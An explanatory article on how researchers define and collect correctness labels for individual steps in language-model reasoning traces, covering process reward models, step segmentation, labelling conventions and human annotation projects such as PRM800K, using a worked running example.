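# Ground truth for intermediate reasoning steps in language models

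## Reasoning traces, steps and the need for labels

In machine learning, ground truth means the labels that people accept as correct when they train or test a model. When a language model solves a problem in writing, these labels can describe its final answer or each step of its reasoning. Final answers are usually easy to label, because a program can compare them with known answers. Steps are much harder to label, and a correct final answer does not prove that every step is correct, because a model can make a false step and still reach the right answer.

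A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Current models usually write out their working before they answer, mainly because this improves the answers. The working from one attempt at a problem is a *trace*, which many papers call a chain of thought. A *step* is one unit of a trace, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a line of a proof, that receives its own label.

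Suppose the problem is to add up the integers from 1 to 20 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and a model writes this trace:

1. The multiples of 3 are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. They sum to 63.
2. The multiples of 5 are 5, 10, 15 and 20. They sum to 50.
3. I have counted no number twice, so the total is 63 + 50 = 113.
4. Wait, I counted 15 twice. The total is 113 − 15 = 98.

The answer, 98, is right. Step 3 is false, because 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5 and appears in both sums.

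A trace has steps s₁, …, sₙ and ends in an answer y, and the problem has a known right answer y*. The *outcome label* is 1 if y = y* and 0 otherwise. *Step labels* are n bits, one per step, assigned under a stated definition of a correct step. In the example, the outcome label is 1. If a correct step is one that is true and follows from what comes before it, the step labels are 1, 1, 0, 1. Some other definitions would label step 3 or step 4 differently. Most widely used benchmarks score only the outcome, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because outcome scores are simple, objective and easy to compare across models.

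An outcome label of 0 is not very informative either, since it doesn't show where the trace went wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written solutions with the errors marked, includes an example in which a model looks for an n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then applies the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and gets the wrong answer. The step label marks the paragraph that contains this incorrect identity.

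Researchers have to choose where one step ends and the next begins. Most cut the trace at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cuts only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, because cutting at every blank line can split a derivation or a piece of code. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the paragraphs, because some solutions came in fragments and others in long blocks. This choice affects the labels. If steps 3 and 4 of the example were in the same paragraph, one label would have to cover both a false claim and its correction.

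A *prefix* is the problem together with the trace up to and including a given step. The prefix at step 3 contains the problem, the two sums and the claim that the total is 113. Anyone who judges step 3 from its prefix does not see the correction, which comes later.

Two kinds of tool depend on step labels. A *verifier* is any model that scores or labels the steps of a trace from the text. It may be a *process reward model*, which researchers train on step labels, or a *judge model*, a general language model that they prompt to assess the steps. The second kind of tool uses a language model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and that the model uses to make its next prediction. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these hidden states, such as whether the latest step is correct. Probes and process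 reward models need step labels for training. A judge model doesn't, but researchers still need labels to test how good it is.

### Right answers with false steps

In the running example, a later step corrects the error, but a wrong step can also lead to a right answer in other ways. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies these using four annotators' review of a small model's output. Sometimes the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model computes x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks only for |x|. Sometimes an invalid method happens to give the correct number, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. The model may also test a rule on three cases and conclude that it always holds, or assume that a triangle is equilateral when the case that matters happens to be the equilateral one. The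 most frequent fault in the sample was performing an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

The last of their six categories, the "miracle step", gave the paper its title. In a miracle step, the right expression appears after confused reasoning that does not lead to it. To find the source of such answers, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, against 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed success. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers from its training data. The test does not prove this, because the right answer could be among 64 guesses without having been memorised, but it does suggest that the written working did not always produce the answer.

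Zheng and colleagues measured how common this is at several levels of difficulty. Experts looked for the earliest error in solutions that twelve open models of the time gave to problems from four public collections. The table counts only solutions whose final answer was correct.

| Collection | Level | Correct-answer solutions | With an error in the reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
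| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

For every model in the study, correct answers were less informative about the reasoning as problems got harder. However, those models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. Of the 237 traces, 154 ended in the right answer, and 24 of those (about 16%) contained a false step. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the subject is different and the physics study counted only false claims, whereas Zheng's annotators could also mark a step wrong for leaving out a necessary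 justification.

Most of the 24 errors were fairly harmless. Eight, including the running example, were in an approach that the model dropped or a claim that it later repaired. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were algebra or arithmetic slips too small to change the answer. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. In one, the model had to say whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the *amplitude* falls, when in fact the frequency falls because the mute adds mass. In the other, the model had to count the eigenvalues below 14 and wrongly took two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, to be equal. The count was still right because both are below 14.

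A larger study found a higher rate of defects in the reasoning behind correct answers, but its evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues ran the open model Nemotron 3 Super 64 times on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The model answered correctly in 1,536 of its 1,920 attempts, and a panel of judge models found at least one defect in 505 of those, or 33%. The judges were not human experts, and they counted minor defects. The traces were also very long, at roughly 150 steps each, so each had many places where an error could occur. The panel's verdicts are still informative, because it found far more defects that it rated fatal where the answer was wrong (2.31 per trace) than where it was right (0.17).

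All these rates are the share of right answers whose traces contain an error. The share of flawed traces that still reach a right answer is quite different. It was 22% (24 of 107) in the physics study and 49.5% in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text. *GRACE* treats any departure from the text as an error, so even a true fact that the model recalled from memory can count as one.

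An outcome label can nonetheless seem like a decent substitute, although it cannot locate an error within a trace. Yeadon and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical checker that flags a trace exactly when its final answer is wrong. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed traces, missing the 24 that reach the right answer, and raises no false alarms on the 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and clean traces, is 0.888. None of the eight judge models in the study scored as high without access to the right answer.

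### What step labels are for

One use of step scores is choosing among answers. A model attempts the same problem many times, a verifier scores the steps of each attempt, and the user keeps the attempt with the best score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the early use of process reward models and search as a later one. In search, the verifier scores unfinished traces and the program abandons the weak ones. An unfinished trace has no answer to check, so search needs a judgement on the steps so far.

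Training is another. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out the arithmetic of a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

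Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the group has four attempts, the running example is one of two that reach 98, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the example's advantage is +1, which applies to every token in the trace. Training therefore reinforces "I have counted no number twice" as strongly as the two correct sums. Step labels would allow a different reward for step 3.

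Step labels also help to find and fix faults. Wang and colleagues had the same model retry the problems from the 877 traces in which their panel had found a defect. Originally, 57.6% of these traces had the right answer. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when the model received only the locations of the suspect steps, and to 76.2% when it also received a description of each defect and its severity. The added descriptions account for the second gain, but the first is harder to interpret because a retry might have helped even without the locations.

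A researcher may also want to know whether a model's hidden states differ between true and false steps, for instance whether they encode that the total of 113 is wrong before the correction appears in the text. Outcome labels are poorly suited to this because a probe trained on them can do well just by detecting how hard the problem is. Yeadon and colleagues mention this shortcut as a risk whenever someone predicts correctness across different questions. Steps 2 and 3 of the example belong to the same problem and trace, so difficulty cannot explain a difference between them.

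An error that the model soon corrects hardly matters if the aim is a sound overall argument, but it does matter if the aim is to train a probe to recognise false statements from the model's internal states. If the final answer is right, copying the outcome label onto every step would label that error "correct". Copying the label also causes mistakes in failed solutions, where most of the steps may be fine. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by leading models of that year to open-ended mathematics problems, and 1,080 of the steps were correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, yet only 4 of its 72 solutions were right from start to finish.

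### Why proofs need them most

A request for a proof that there are infinitely many primes already states the conclusion. Every attempt ends with that same statement, whether or not the argument is valid, so comparing final lines can't show which proofs are correct. A proof's correctness depends on its steps and on whether they establish the claim.

Even when a problem has a final answer, checking that answer is a weak test of the accompanying proof. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) asked models for full written proofs on competition problems with known answers. They compared simpler checks on 200 of the solutions with a strong judge model's verdict on the whole proof. Checking the answer alone agreed with that verdict 73.0% of the time. Adding a check that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact raised agreement to 91.5%.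 The reference verdicts came from a model, but when the researchers reviewed the 17 remaining disagreements by hand, they agreed with the judge model in 13.

A small error in a proof can also invalidate later results that build on it. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 because of a single sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

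## Deciding what counts as a correct step

Two careful people can label the same step differently without either making a mistake. They may disagree about where the step begins and ends, what makes a step correct, or how to treat a step that builds on an earlier error. Researchers therefore have to settle these points before collecting labels.

### Where to cut the trace

Researchers have no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, lists four ways they divide reasoning into steps: by token or sentence, at fixed markers such as blank lines, at points where the model writes a special token or becomes uncertain about the next token, and by asking a language model to divide the text.

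PRM800K, an influential collection of about 800,000 human step labels, separates steps at line breaks, and many later projects followed it. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that few researchers have tested whether line breaks or blank lines are good places to cut. According to *StepWiser* (2025), a common problem is that models tend to put a blank line before and after an equation, which makes it a separate step from the sentence that explains it. In the running example, this could split step 3 into "I have counted no number twice", which is false, and "63 + 50 = 113", which is true. Zheng and colleagues' survey of process reward models reports that these verifiers sometimes penalise valid partial steps only because the cut fell in an awkward place.

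Several projects have tried to cut more sensibly:

- *StepWiser* teaches the model to mark off its own steps, each of which should be a complete logical move.
- *ATTNPO* (2026) cuts at a blank line only if a signal phrase follows it, makes an exception for phrases that express confusion, and joins very short segments to a neighbour.
- *PRPO* (2026) cuts at the tokens where the model was most uncertain, provided that the cuts are at least a minimum number of tokens apart.
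- *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives every step the same token budget and then extends it to the next line break.

Fixed budgets and minimum lengths prevent tiny fragments, but they take no account of where an argument begins or ends.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) measured how splitting reasoning traces into paragraphs or sentences affects labels for the kind of thinking in each unit, such as deriving a result or organising information. On 100 traces, switching from paragraphs to sentences raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3, and the annotation cost rose in proportion. The share of units that contained only one kind of thinking rose from 73.2% to 89.0%. The overall mix of labels changed little, and the largest shift was about 6 percentage points.

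Correctness labels are probably more sensitive to how a trace is divided into steps, because one false sentence makes a whole paragraph wrong. If a trace has 100 sentences in 20 paragraphs, and five of those paragraphs contain one false sentence each, then 5% of the sentences are wrong but 25% of the paragraphs are. Error rates from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers divided the traces in the same way.

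### Which property to label

Most step labels are about *local validity*, the standard already applied to the running example: a step is true and follows from what precedes it, whatever happens later. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning behind right answers, gives a similar definition in symbols. P is the problem, Hᵢ₋₁ is the list of steps before sᵢ, and eⱼ is 1 if step sᵢ contains an error of type j and 0 otherwise. With m types of error,

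V(sᵢ | P, Hᵢ₋₁) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₘ),

which is 1 only if the step contains no error of any type. The whole solution counts as correct only if V is 1 for every step. In the running example V is 0 for step 3, so the whole solution counts as incorrect, despite the later correction.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that validity supports claims about a model's reasoning ability more directly than faithfulness does. It recommends checking validity mechanically where possible, for example by recomputing arithmetic or running a proof checker. Local validity is also the natural label for a probe that should detect false statements.

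A step can be true without following from anything, like the miracle steps of the previous section. Assumptions also make steps hard to judge. A proof by contradiction begins with a statement that its author believes to be false, and a case analysis supposes incompatible things in turn. These steps are legitimate, and a labeller has to judge later steps under whichever assumption is in force. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks these assumptions. In one example, a model solving a logic puzzle made a deduction that contradicted an assumption from 24 steps earlier. An ordinary process reward model missed the error and flagged the later step that rightly dropped the assumption.

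*Sufficient justification* is a stricter standard, under which a step must also give enough of the argument for a reader to check it. Every theorem follows from the axioms in principle, so requiring a step to follow from what precedes it excludes little without a limit on how large a jump is acceptable. People disagree about that limit. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) mentions the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as necessary and another as unnecessary. In *Hard2Verify*, a step that says "X follows from Y" gets no credit if the solution has not adequately justified Y. This strictness suits proofs, where an unexplained jump can hide the whole difficulty of the problem. It is less suitable for a probe of truth, because it puts true but poorly supported statements in the same class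 as false ones.

A step can also be valid and *useless*. In the game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. From 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 7 − 5 = 2 is equally correct, but no combination of 2, 4 and 6 makes 24. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures usefulness from the model's own confidence. If ℓₖ is the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer after step k, the step's reward is

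Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ).

A step that only repeats earlier work therefore scores zero. Such labels help to shorten traces, but they are poor evidence of whether a step is true, and a careful check that confirms an earlier conclusion may score zero. Useless and invalid steps also differ in how often they accompany wrong answers. Li and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, on three kinds of puzzle. Traces in which it drew a conclusion that did not follow from its established results had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with other traces of the same length on the same task. Traces in which it needlessly repeated a check had 0.37 times the odds.

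*Continuation value* is the probability that a continuation sampled from the prefix reaches the right answer. If researchers know the answer, they can estimate this probability without human labels by having a model finish the problem several times. But the estimate depends on the model as well as the step, because a strong model may recover from a false step and a weak one may fail even when every step so far is correct. In the running example, if the model usually corrects its double counting of 15 later on, the continuation value after step 3 is high even though step 3 is false.

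Continuation value is a reasonable guide to which attempt to pursue but a poor guide to where the mistake is. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same 860,000 training samples in two ways, by sampled continuations and by a judge model, and trained a verifier on each set. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the earliest error, the one trained on continuation labels did worse, with an average score of 40.1 against 46.5. It did slightly better at choosing the best of eight solutions, at 65.9% against 65.3%.

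Finally, a trace is *faithful* if it accurately represents the computation that produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that some papers use the word to mean only consistency with the problem and the earlier steps. A valid trace can be unfaithful if the model reached its answer in some other way and wrote the argument afterwards. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts judged 1,183 traces from four models. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with right answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers to be faithful.

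These labels are less certain than labels of validity. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so the experts relied on visible signs, most often skipped steps. A skipped step may only mean that the model left out part of its justification. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a more direct test. It interrupts the model after each step, makes it answer immediately, and finds the first step at which this forced answer is right. If the model in the running example already answered 98 after step 2, that would suggest that steps 3 and 4 had little to do with how it found the answer, though step 3 would still be false.

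### What to do after an error

Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, give the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when the correct value is 3. Suppose the next step is x² = 4. This follows from the previous step but is false, so its label depends on whether the labeller checks the inference or the claim.

Labeling a trace only up to its first wrong step saves work and avoids many disputes over whether later steps are correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) takes this approach. In its example, a model evaluating a logical expression drops a pair of brackets and then evaluates the altered expression without further mistakes. The researchers considered the correctness of the later steps undefined and discarded them. Zheng and colleagues likewise asked their annotators only for the earliest error.

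Another option is to count everything after the error as wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, do this by labelling prefixes instead of steps. Their label y is 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 if it does not. A longer prefix still contains every error of the shorter one, so

y(prefix at step t + 1) ≥ y(prefix at step t),

and the label can never return to 0. *Hard2Verify* has a slightly milder rule, under which a later step is wrong if it derives from the mistake. A step that does not depend on the mistake can still be right.

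These conventions work poorly for traces that correct themselves. Step 4 of the running example is true, follows from the lists in steps 1 and 2, and repairs the error. If labelling stops at the first error, step 4 gets no label, and the verifier's training data contains no correct steps that come after a wrong one. If every later step counts as wrong, the verifier learns to classify the correction as an error. This mattered less when models seldom revised their work, but current reasoning models often do.

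Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three process reward models on two sets of solutions that all had right answers. In the first set every step was correct, and in the second each solution included an error and its correction. From the first set to the second, the reward models' acceptance rates fell from 98% to 88%, from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues count a self-corrected solution as correct, so they treat these rejections as failures. Under the formula in *Right Is Not Enough*, the same solutions are incorrect, so the reward models were right to reject them.

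The third option is to judge each step afresh, which requires a rule for steps that rely on an earlier error. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, a step is wrong if it builds on the error, and correct if it fixes the error or begins a new, sound approach. The rule in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, is more lenient. If a model mistakenly identifies a dog bark, a later step that merely restates this can still be correct, but one that uses the bark to choose an answer is wrong. Jia and colleagues suggest keeping prefix labels for such traces by judging only the part of the argument that the model has not withdrawn. The prefix would then become correct again at step 4.

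Labellers also need to know whether they may read ahead. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows a judge model the rest of the trace and asks whether any later correction addresses a flaw that began in the current step. In the running example, step 4 would show the judge the error in step 3. But the prompt also counts a "misleading direction" as a flaw, which mixes validity with usefulness, because the judge could mark a true step wrong for leading towards a dead end.

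### Whether to grade severity

A binary label does not distinguish a slip of notation from a failed argument. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, therefore uses two grades of error. A *fatal error* invalidates the overall argument or prevents it from establishing the conclusion. A *recoverable error* is a local fault that a small correction or a little more justification would fix without changing the main strategy.

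In one example from Kong and colleagues, a model has to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. At step 5 it confuses two sign conventions for curvature, which is a recoverable error. At step 9 it concludes that the circle is the shortest curve because any shortest curve must be a circle. This error is fatal because the model has never proved that a shortest curve exists. An annotator who stopped at the first error would have recorded the sign error and missed the reason the proof fails. Kong and colleagues therefore told their experts to read the whole proof and record every recoverable error before the first fatal one. The experts did not have to record anything after the fatal error.

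Severity can also be hard to grade. Step 3 of the running example is recoverable because one subtraction repairs it. If the trace had ended there, the answer would have been wrong, and a grader could reasonably have called the step fatal. It can also be unclear whether something is an error at all. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 proofs that the experts had accepted. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, often treating conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Reducing the grades to a binary label also removes the information about severity. Kong and colleagues call a proof fully correct only if it has no errors of either grade, so a proof with one sign slip gets the same label as one with a fatal gap.

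The table applies all these definitions to the running example.

| Definition or convention | Step 1: multiples of 3 | Step 2: multiples of 5 | Step 3: "no number twice", total 113 | Step 4: correction to 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local validity | right | right | wrong | right |
| Sufficient justification | right | right | wrong | right |
| Usefulness | right | right | debatable | right |
| Continuation value | right | right | right, if the model often recovers | right |
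| Faithfulness | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Stop at the first error | right | right | wrong | no label |
| First error, all later steps wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Judge each step afresh | right | right | wrong | right |
| Severity | no error | no error | recoverable | no error |

Step 3's usefulness is debatable because its false claim contributes nothing, although step 4 uses its sum of 113. Faithfulness is unknown because we can't tell from the text alone how the model found its answer. Step 3 could be plainly right only in the continuation value row, so continuation value is a risky source of labels for anyone who wants examples of false statements.

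### What a mismatch costs

Training a verifier under one convention and testing it under another causes problems. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a probable case. Its training labels come from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. The labels mark the first unjustified step and every later step as wrong. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. When a step is true but unjustified, a verifier trained on the Lean labels should therefore place the first error earlier than ProcessBench's reference label does.

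The results fit this account. With the same base model and training recipe, the verifier trained on Lean labels beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks but lost on ProcessBench, 74.9 to 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also found that the number of flags placed before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379 across three checkpoints, or saved versions, from a longer training run.

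They suspect that the convention explains most of the gap, but they have not tested this. Only the last two checkpoints share training data, so the change of data could have caused part of the rise. ProcessBench's short solutions also resemble those in PRM800K, which would favour the other verifier under any convention. Some early flags may also be false alarms about well-justified steps. Testing the explanation would require reading the early flags and counting how many fall on true but unjustified steps. Until someone does this, the 8.1-point gap does not reliably show which verifier is better at finding errors.

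Another of their examples shows how far a convention can depart from the ordinary meaning of "wrong". A model had to prove that a sum of quadratic functions is zero at two points. After eighteen correct steps it wrote, in effect, "Let S denote the sum of all the aᵢ", and stopped. A definition like this can't be false, but LeanPRM's convention marks the last step of an unfinished proof as wrong. The four commercial models in the comparison accepted all nineteen steps, which counted as a miss even though they were right about every step and wrong only about whether the proof was complete.

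Researchers can sometimes avoid a clash between labelling rules by changing how they score verifiers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instructed verifiers to mark every step after the first error as wrong, but the default score of PRMBench, another benchmark, counts only the steps that contain errors as incorrect. That score would have penalised every verifier that followed the instruction, so the researchers scored only whether each verifier found the first error.

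Labels on every step can be converted into first-error labels, but not the reverse, because a dataset that stops at the first error has no labels for later steps. It is safer to record at the start whether each step is false, unjustified or merely dependent on an earlier error, and whether the model later withdraws it. Researchers can then derive first-error labels, fresh judgements of each step, or a set of plainly false statements for a probe.

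## Labels from human annotators

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people read traces and mark the mistakes. Researchers often use human labels to test cheaper ones. However, human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and annotators disagree more on harder problems.

### How a labelling project works

*Hard2Verify*, the competition mathematics benchmark described earlier, followed a typical sequence. It took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, giving priority to open-ended ones, and had three models each write one solution per problem. Removing faulty outputs and solutions made up of a few long, dense steps left 200 of the 240 solutions.

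Next they wrote instructions, which have to settle cases that a short definition leaves open. For example, if a solution claims that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator has to check that the argument carries over. If a proof omits a case, there is no sentence to mark as wrong, so the annotator marks the conclusion. In a pilot study of the instructions, the researchers labelled three solutions themselves, went through samples with the annotators, and revised the instructions in response to feedback. In the main phase, each solution went through one round of grading and three rounds of review, in which annotators resolved their disagreements.

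No procedure resolves every disagreement between annotators, and researchers usually discard the solutions that remain disputed. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution. If the three disagreed, a fourth expert labelled it, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed.

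Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let annotators discuss their disagreements in writing when labelling *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of science and logic problems. Three annotators each marked the first error in a solution and gave a reason. If their labels differed, each read the others' reasons and either accepted them or wrote a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and could change their labels. Sun and colleagues kept a solution if at least two of the three then agreed, and discarded about 15% overall. This lower rate doesn't show that their labels are better, because two matching labels are easier to get than three. Annotators may also reach agreement because one notices a real oversight or because one gives in.

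### An early study of trace error

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used human step labels to compare ways of training a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a "major mistake". A step contained a major mistake if its information was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". A true step could therefore also count if it committed the model to a dead end.

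The main measure was the *trace error rate*, the share of right answers whose traces contain at least one wrong step. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly answers 12, but its trace contains the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

One model learned from its own attempts that had reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate complete human-written solutions. They gave wrong final answers almost equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems, but the trace error rate was 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second.

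However, the trace error rates are imprecise. Two annotators judged each trace, and the figures above are averages over the two. For the model trained on final answers, the rate is 7.9% if both annotators have to find an error and 31.7% if one is enough. For the other model, the rates are 4.8% and 18.0%. The model trained on final answers does worse under either rule, but the rule affects the rates more than the training method does.

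The best system in the study reduced final-answer error from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. Its reward model had learned only from final answers. Surprisingly, this kind of reward model's judgements of individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning may lead to a good outcome more often.

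Even for grade-school problems, finding reliable annotators was difficult. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 joined the project. Uesato and colleagues later removed the work of four of these annotators, about a fifth of the training data, because they agreed too rarely with the others. The final training set contained 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers had also asked annotators to write a corrected version of each wrong step, but gave this up because they could not explain the task precisely enough.

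### PRM800K

PRM800K, the collection mentioned earlier, is about 80 times larger. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for about 12,000 problems from MATH, the collection of competition problems. Labellers gave each step one of three labels, which the paper's appendix defines as follows:

- A *neutral* step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify.
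- A *positive* step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- A *negative* step is any other step.

In the running example, steps 1 and 2 are positive and step 3 is negative. A remark that 15 is odd would be neutral, because it is true but doesn't help.

The paper's main text describes the labels a little differently, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is still valid. The two versions can give the same step different labels. For example, a step that states the correct result of a long calculation without showing the working is negative under the appendix's definition, because a reader can't easily verify it, but could be positive under the main text's. A negative label in PRM800K therefore does not always mean that the step is false, and anyone who wants false statements for a probe should check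 the negative steps first.

Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution. They thought a reference solution might bias labellers towards one method, whereas the answer could help them notice their own misunderstandings. Zheng and colleagues' labellers were experts with doctoral-level training, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed the labelling and made the labels worse. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions, but still told them to check every step.

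A reference solution can bias an annotator. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a judge model compared AI-written proofs with a more extensive human proof. It reported a missing case that the problem had not asked for, and two experts overturned three of its verdicts. A person could make the same mistake. On hard problems, though, an annotator who doesn't know how to solve the problem is probably a bigger risk.

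Lightman and colleagues collected their labels in two phases. In phase 1, the model proposed several alternatives for each step and the labeller judged them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or a neutral one if none was positive. If every alternative was negative, the labeller could write a step. This worked badly because many of the alternatives were nearly identical, and solutions often went through long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but hardly advanced the argument. Other solutions needed constant correction. Phase 1 produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total.

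In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues had two reasons for this. Stopping there kept the work similar to judging whether a whole solution was correct, since a labeller with no answer to check has to look for a mistake anyway. It also simplified the comparison with outcome labels, because step labels then add only the location of the first mistake.

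Phase 2 also changed which solutions people saw. Most labels on obvious mistakes teach a verifier little, so Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their current process reward model scored highly but which ended in the wrong answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these (unless the automatic check of the answer was itself mistaken). They did this in ten rounds:

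1. The model wrote many solutions to each problem.
2. The reward model ranked them.
3. People labelled the highest-ranked solutions with wrong answers.
4. The researchers retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

Human labels cost too much to test this strategy directly, so Lightman and colleagues simulated it, using their largest reward model in place of the labellers. Choosing convincing wrong answers made about 2.6 times as efficient use of the labels as choosing solutions at random. However, retraining between rounds made training unstable in the simulation and did not improve the results.

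This strategy left PRM800K with few solutions that reach the correct answer. Their share fell from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2. A solution like the running example would rarely have reached a phase 2 labeller, because its final answer is right. PRM800K therefore contains many persuasive errors that lead to wrong answers, but few false steps in solutions that end correctly.

To check the labellers, researchers marked in advance which steps in certain solutions could reasonably count as wrong. Before phase 2, each labeller had to agree with these reference labels at least 75% of the time on 30 problems. Further test problems appeared at random during the work, and Lightman and colleagues removed labellers whose work fell too far in quality. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing the quality-control items and the steps where a labeller could not complete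 the task, they used about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training.

### Measuring agreement

Simple percentages can make labels look more reliable than they are. If two annotators each flag a random tenth of the traces without reading them, they will still agree 82% of the time, mostly because both leave the same traces unflagged. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

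Here pₒ is the share of items the two annotators agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Uesato and colleagues' annotators judged whether traces with right answers were correct throughout. They agreed on 87% of the traces, but kappa was only 0.34. The invented counts below, for 200 traces, reproduce both figures.

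| | B finds no error | B finds an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds no error | 165 | 13 | 178 |
| A finds an error | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

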